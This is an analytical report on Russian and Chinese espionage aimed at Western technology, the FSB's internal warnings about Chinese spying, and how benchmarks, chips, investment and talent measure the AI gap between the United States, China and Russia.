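European intelligence chiefs describe a broad Russian effort to get Western technology, but they don't name AI companies among its targets. *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology* (Burrows, 2026) reports that the Swedish security service sees Russia going after the defence industry, research on the Gripen fighter jet, and civilian cameras and lasers that could go into weapons. Finland's intelligence chief listed space, quantum, arctic and marine technology, and said Russia also needs restricted computer technology and software updates for its machine tools. Most of these are things a country at war needs soon or can no longer buy.

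Some older cases are more closely related to AI. In 2020 the AIVD exposed an SVR officer at the Russian embassy in The Hague who had built a network of sources in Dutch high-tech companies. The AIVD said he was interested in AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology. Cursor's *NRC removes suggestion of role TU/e and ASML in espionage incident* reports that NRC first suggested ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology were likely targets, then removed the passage after both called it unsubstantiated. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers it linked to the SVR had read some of its executives' email. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main partners, but it said the hackers had initially been looking for what the company knew about them.

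American agencies have published no comparable case of a Russian attempt on a frontier developer. Their advisory on distillation covered only Chinese companies, and the NSA's December 2026 warning included no examples.

Russia may be trying to steal AI models or training methods without anyone noticing, or Western governments may be keeping cases secret. But Russia also has less reason than China to take the risk. It is short of chips, so it would gain less from the theft, and its companies can download good Chinese models for free. Some Russian users already seem to rely on Chinese services, judging by the defence-related Russian data that DeepSeek passed on to Anthropic. However, Sweden's security service thinks Russia now cares less about being identified after an attack, which would make a risky break-in more likely.

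### Treason cases against scientists

Russia has protected its own secrets mainly by prosecuting people. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. In 2024 courts sentenced two of them, Anatoly Maslov to 14 years and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over secrets at a 2017 conference in China, and that he insisted the information was freely available online. Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist from the same city, died in July 2022, two days after the FSB took him from the hospital treating him for cancer. His family said the accusation concerned lectures he had given in China.

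These convictions are formally court findings, but they deserve much less confidence than the verdict on German A. The trials were closed to the public, Russian courts almost never acquit people of treason, and the public can't see what the scientists allegedly revealed. In a 2023 open letter, colleagues of the Novosibirsk scientists wrote that the institute had checked their papers and talks for restricted information, and warned that researchers could no longer tell which ordinary work might lead to a treason charge.

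Hosaka (2022), in *Putin's Counterintelligence State*, argues that since the invasion of Ukraine the FSB has also had the task of mobilising society for war. If so, some of the prosecutions of scientists may be meant to frighten other scientists. That could stop leaks, but it also discourages the foreign contacts that might help researchers in a sanctioned country keep up with their field. The best-known cases concern missiles and lasers, not AI, but AI researchers invited to China still have good reason to be careful.

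### The FSB document on China

The accusations involving China fit with an internal FSB document that The New York Times reported on in June 2025. The eight-page document sets priorities for countering Chinese spies, whom it calls "the enemy", and describes a "tense and dynamically developing" intelligence struggle between Russia and China.

According to an FSB document, Chinese services try to recruit Russian officials, businesspeople and scientists to learn how Russia fights with drones, modernises its weapons and counters Western ones. The services also look for disgruntled or indebted employees of aircraft research institutes, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of the *NYT* report. The document orders officers to collect data from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and to hack the phones of suspected spies. It also warns them not to call China a threat in public, and they need senior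 officials' approval for any sensitive step.

A crime group called Ares Leaks was selling FSB files and gave this one to reporters as a free sample. The New York Times (2025) showed it to six Western intelligence agencies, and all six thought it looked authentic. Their word alone wouldn't be enough, because Western agencies would welcome a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, but the newspaper independently confirmed some of the details, including that the Russian government warns people who travel to China for work. The document is undated and may be a draft, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's FSB calls China the enemy*, which places it in late 2023 or early 2024.

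RBC-Ukraine reports that the FSB started Entente-4, its programme against Chinese spying, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, while Ratzan dates it to after the invasion. If the earlier date is right, the FSB distrusted China before the war made Russia so dependent on it.

Security companies have found signs of the spying that worries the FSB. The New York Times' *China Unleashes Hackers Against Its Friend Russia, Seeking War Secrets* (2025) reports that groups linked to the Chinese government have repeatedly hacked Russian companies and agencies. The Record's *Researchers report rare intrusion by suspected Chinese hackers into Russian tech firm* describes another case, found by the American company Symantec, and mentions that Moscow-based Kaspersky had found tools linked to Chinese groups in Russian government and technology networks. Kaspersky's finding is especially persuasive because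 a Russian company gains little by embarrassing Russia's main partner.

China and Russia don't automatically share what they steal, and each has to guard against the other as well as the United States. An American company that treats them as a single adversary may therefore misjudge both. Chinese spies are after what Russia has learned in Ukraine, but none of the published accounts of the FSB document lists AI models or training methods among the Russian technology that China wants.

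### Promises of cooperation on AI

Russia and China publicly promise to work together. In a joint statement in May 2024, they agreed to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology. At the end of that year, Putin told his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models, to build up AI cooperation with China.

Leaked papers from secret military meetings give a clearer idea of what China and Russia each want. At a forum in Guangzhou in November 2023, a researcher at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences proposed that the two countries jointly develop swarms of attack drones. Russia would share its battlefield experience, and China would supply AI and mass production, according to *Shooting Starlink*, an investigation by The Insider with Der Spiegel and Le Monde. China had 160 types of such drones but almost no combat experience with them. Another Chinese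 presentation suggested that China provide chips and electronics and Russia provide raw materials and components.

The slides record Chinese proposals, which Russia may not have accepted. The Chinese parts in the V2U don't prove there was a joint programme either, because Russian companies could have bought them commercially. An anonymous source supplied the papers. The reporters used flight records to confirm who attended separate talks in Moscow on missile defence, but those records don't confirm the drone plans.

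If the estimated date of the FSB document is right, China was offering AI in exchange for Russia's combat experience at about the time the FSB was warning that Chinese spies were trying to steal knowledge of it. The warning is consistent with such an exchange, because Russia has few other things that China's AI developers and arms makers need, and the more of its battlefield data leaks, the less it can get in return for the rest.

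Russia also has little protection if China decides to share less of its technology. In 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best AI models, and a general promise to hold consultations wouldn't oblige them to exempt Russia.

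## How far apart the United States, China and Russia are in AI

The United States has the most capable AI models. On broad tests in the spring and summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind. The American lead in computing power is much larger. Russia has no frontier model. Most of the widely quoted figures that suggest China has caught up cover a narrow set of skills or express the gap in a way that makes it look small.

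### What a time lag measures

A time lag is the number of months between one country's models reaching a score and another country's models reaching the same score. If an American company releases a model in March and a Chinese company releases one with the same score in October, the lag between releases is seven months. But if the American company had finished its model the previous November and held it back for four months, the lag in ability would be eleven months. If the Chinese company had also held its model back for a month, the lag in ability would be ten months.

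Companies do hold models back. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting such a model can greatly change the estimated gap between the US and China. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put China's lag at under two months by comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, then at about six months after allowing for Mythos.

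Most published lags are backward lags, which measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01 used trend lines to estimate a backward lag of about five months. On the same trend lines, Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its announcement.

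### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, has published the most careful comparisons. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. Testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers and gave the model tasks from nine benchmarks in five fields, including programming, hacking and mathematics. They committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

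CAISI uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for marking exams to combine the results. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

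DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The difference is large for anyone who wants a model to work alone, because a long job consists of many such tasks.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. On the three mathematics contests that CAISI used, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, slightly better than Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. One possible reason for the difference is that questions from public tests get into a model's training data. Another is that the contests have become too easy to separate good models from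 better ones. The second must account for some of the difference, because V4 Pro also did badly on a set of hacking challenges that anyone can download.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8. The lag seems to have shrunk from the eight months found for DeepSeek's model to six, but this may not mean much, because the second evaluation left out the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek's model had trailed badly.

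Kimi K3, the model that persuaded many people that China had caught up, came out a week after that report. In the joint British and American test on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI tested only hacking, so they gave no overall time lag for Kimi K3.

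CAISI is an interested party. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST press release that "American AI dominates". CAISI also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get lower scores on the hacking tests. Still, it publishes its methods, and anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests.

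### Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model, which is also when journalists write about it. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the index, between a Google model from late March and an OpenAI model from mid-April, so it was three to four months behind. Three prominent Chinese models released later that year, by December, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored no higher, while Google reached 154 in November. If no other Chinese model had scored higher, the lag at the end of the year was about nine months.

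More recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average difference in score at eight points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so an eight-point difference would suggest a lag of almost seven months. The measured lag is probably shorter because progress comes in jumps. When a closed model moves eight points ahead, the difference in score is large immediately, but the time lag has only begun to grow.

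These scores are also approximate. Epoch AI's range for a typical model extends about two points above and below its score, and two points is nearly two months of progress at the frontier.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes another popular index, which gives more weight to everyday office and programming work. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on it, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Counterpoint Research, 2026). From this score, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, while a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index implied 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 is especially good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

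The Chinese model Kimi K3 is much worse than some American models at difficult mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. The same article reports that Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages.

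Commentators drew different conclusions from these results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggested that China's lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated estimate of six to nine. Lambert's range agrees best with the broad tests.

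### Gaps given in percent

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Stanford bases this comparison on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

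A percentage gap between such ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent gap is 40 points, which means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in web design by a similar margin, 1,679 points to 1,631, which means voters preferred Kimi's pages about 57 percent of the time.

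Stanford's previous report gave the gap as 1.7 percent in February 2025, so by this measure the American lead had grown slightly over the following year. Arena's voters tend to ask questions that most good models can answer, and they can't easily tell which of two long proofs is correct. Arena is therefore a better measure of which model people enjoy using than of which could do an engineer's job.

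Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, uses a different measure. It put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. Caixin had reported a lower figure, 2.7 percent, in April, so the two figures can't come from the same measure.

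### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Period or date | Chinese model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, all models | 2023 to 2025 | best at each time | 7 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index, voters' preferences | reported April 2026 | best at the time | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, open against closed | January to May 2026 | mostly Chinese open-weight models | 4 months on average |
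| CAISI, nine benchmarks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Secrecy makes the American lead look smaller than it is. A Chinese company that needs users has good reason to publish a model as soon as it works, while American companies spend weeks on safety tests and, since June 2026, on government review. The America First Policy Institute estimates that unreleased American models are about two months ahead of public ones, which would turn a lag of four to eight months into one of six to ten. This is only a rough correction, because Chinese companies also have unreleased models and nobody outside knows how good they are. Some of China's apparent progress in the summer of 2026 may also have been the result of government review delaying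 American releases.

When Chinese companies distill American models, their lag reflects how quickly they can copy as well as how quickly they can invent, and only the ability to invent would let them take the lead. Moonshot's customers still benefit as much from a skill it has copied from Claude as from one it developed itself. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. The next few Chinese releases will test that forecast.

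Since the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. scaling01 considers distillation a possible reason, but also points out that catching up is easier than going first, that the index covers skills companies can readily train for, and that the comparison includes only the two fastest Chinese companies. The scores therefore don't show how much distillation has taken place.

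Companies can also tune a model to widely quoted benchmarks, or publish only the results they like. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agent work. None of the 35 tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. Even on this list, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 benchmarks. American companies choose their benchmarks too, so these practices distort the comparison only if one side does more of them. The gap between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight is a reason to suspect that Chinese companies do, but it is a single case.

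Broad tests with some secret questions deserve the most weight in judging national strength, so a gap of four to eight months is a better summary than "near parity". The narrower tests and the price may be more useful to a business choosing a programming assistant. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

### Chips and computing power

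The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in models. Feith's testimony cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, may produce the equivalent of only 1 to 2 percent of American advanced AI capacity. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had similarly projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Both men want strict export controls, and these figures support their case. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has no reason to flatter Nvidia, and he also rates Huawei's chips far below Nvidia's.

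A country's chip output in one year differs from the stock of chips it can use. Liang put China's total computing power at 5 percent of the American level. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the United States had 75 percent of the capacity and China had 15 percent, a fifth as much. The survey covered only part of the world's clusters and ended in early 2025, before most of that year's enormous American spending. Liang was talking to investors, and a founder who wants money for chips has a reason to stress the shortage. The true figure may be between the two, and either would leave China far behind.

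If Huawei makes so few chips, most of China's AI chips must be foreign. The United States has tightened and loosened its chip controls several times since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences to sell China a capped number of Nvidia's H200 chips, which were older than those American developers were then buying. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The November rule on data centres abroad tightened the controls by restricting one way Chinese companies had rented chips they couldn't buy.

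In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The regulators wanted to create customers for Chinese chipmakers. China's own policy is therefore partly the cause of the chip shortage, although the American controls gave Beijing the motive.

Smuggling fills some of the gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Prosecutions have covered much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A hundred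 thousand chips would be a small fraction of the American stock, but enough to train a frontier model if they were in one building. Smuggled chips more often arrive in small lots for different buyers, though.

Chinese models are only months behind, even though Chinese companies have so little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher, the equivalent of about two months of progress. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were three times too high, the ratio would still be 40. Better algorithms explain little of the difference in computing, because four months of the usual progress cuts the computing needed by less than a third. More likely, xAI used its chips inefficiently, extra training brought small returns,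 and Moonshot could learn from what others had published or from their models' answers.

American companies use far more of their chips to run experiments and serve customers than to train any one model. If AI agents come to do much of the world's programming and research, a country with 20 times the chips could run up to 20 times as many agents of the same quality. A six-month lag in models would then matter less than the number of copies each side could run. Epoch AI has found that China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip trade.

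### Money and people

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's report on the Stanford index. Stanford put Chinese private investment at $12.4 billion, less than a twentieth as much. Private investment understates China's effort because it leaves out much of the state's support. The biggest technology companies also pay for most of their data centres from their own profits, and the American lead in that spending was roughly nine to one in 2025.

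Chinese developers have recently found it easier to raise money. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its value on the Hong Kong stock exchange rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Investors evidently expect its sales to keep doubling, as they have every year since 2022.

The Stanford index counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. China leads in publications, with 41 percent of the top papers, and in industrial robots. But paper counts are a poor measure of the most advanced work, because the leading American companies now keep their best methods secret. If they published as they did ten years ago, the American share would probably be higher.

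Talent is the most evenly matched of these resources. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. The American lead therefore depends heavily on attracting and keeping Chinese graduates. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China, so China is becoming less dependent on researchers who return from abroad.

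### Military use

No public index compares how well the three armed forces use AI, and budgets are a poor substitute. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, although it later had a dispute with Anthropic. China doesn't publish comparable figures.

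Ranking the countries by combat experience would give a different order. Russia has used AI-guided drones in Ukraine for years, and its engineers can learn each week which ones reached their targets. China has hardly any such experience. American forces have used AI for intelligence and targeting, though mostly against much weaker opponents. Russia may have learned more than either of the others about small weapons that have to work despite jamming, even with worse models and imported parts.

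### Russia's models and computers

Russia's two main developers of language models are Sber, the state-controlled bank, and Yandex, the country's largest internet company. In November 2025 Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch. The model is similar in size and design to DeepSeek's V3, which came out eleven months earlier. This suggests that a Russian company can carry out a training run on the scale of V3's, though it doesn't show that GigaChat 3 Ultra is as good as V3.

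Yandex said in February 2025 that it had built YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its best-known models, by starting from the published weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and training further on its own data. This is legal, and it makes sense because starting from finished weights avoids most of the cost of pre-training. Yandex trained a smaller model in the same series from scratch, so it has the skill to do without Chinese weights, but it may not have enough chips to train its larger models that way.

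Russia's main limit is probably computing power. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer came 19th in the world ranking in 2021 and was the fastest in Russia. It has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, a normal rate for training, those chips would take about six and a half months to complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V3, and more than ten years for one as large as its estimate for GPT-5. Russia has other machines and has probably bought more chips since 2022, though its companies have good reason to hide such purchases. But American developers now train on hundreds of times as many chips as Chervonenkis has, and most of those chips are newer.

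International rankings also place Russia well behind. The 2024 Global AI Index of the British company Tortoise Media ranked it 31st of 83 countries, below India and Brazil. Such rankings combine scores for research, investment, infrastructure and government policy, so they don't measure the quality of models directly, and they may miss military work. Skilled people have also left Russia because of the war. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 information technology specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and were working abroad.

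CAISI and Epoch AI publish time lags for China but not for Russia, so any figure for Russia would be a guess. If GigaChat 3 Ultra is about as good as the Chinese model it resembles, Russia was roughly a year behind China in late 2025, and further behind the United States. The practical gap is smaller for Russian users, because they can download Kimi K3 and run it if they have enough chips.

### The American intelligence assessment

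In their joint annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, the American intelligence agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and say it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). They credit China with a large talent pool, a lot of data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. They consider the United States the leader in innovation, including the design of advanced chips.

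All of this agrees with the public evidence but adds little to it. The AI section takes up about a page and contains no estimate of the lag in models or chips. China's goal for 2030 was already public, since its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by then. The 2025 assessment had made the same point more cautiously, saying China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power, as quoted in BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. However, Defense One (2026) noted that the new report treats AI far more prominently than those of 2024 and 2025.

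The AI section does not mention Russia and describes the contest for leadership as one among "technology powers such as the U.S. and China". Elsewhere the assessment warns about Russian missiles, hackers and sabotage, and says the war and sanctions could deepen Russia's dependence on China. Russia already builds on Alibaba's models and flies drones with Chinese computers in them. The agencies may still consider Russian AI a threat, because the same section says AI can improve targeting and cyberattacks, and Russia is active in both.

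The agencies may know much more than they published, including how good China's unreleased models are. They gave China's target date but didn't estimate whether China will meet it, which avoided the kind of statement that embarrassed the CIA in 1949. Events can't easily prove their judgement wrong, but it is of limited use to an official deciding how strictly to control chips.
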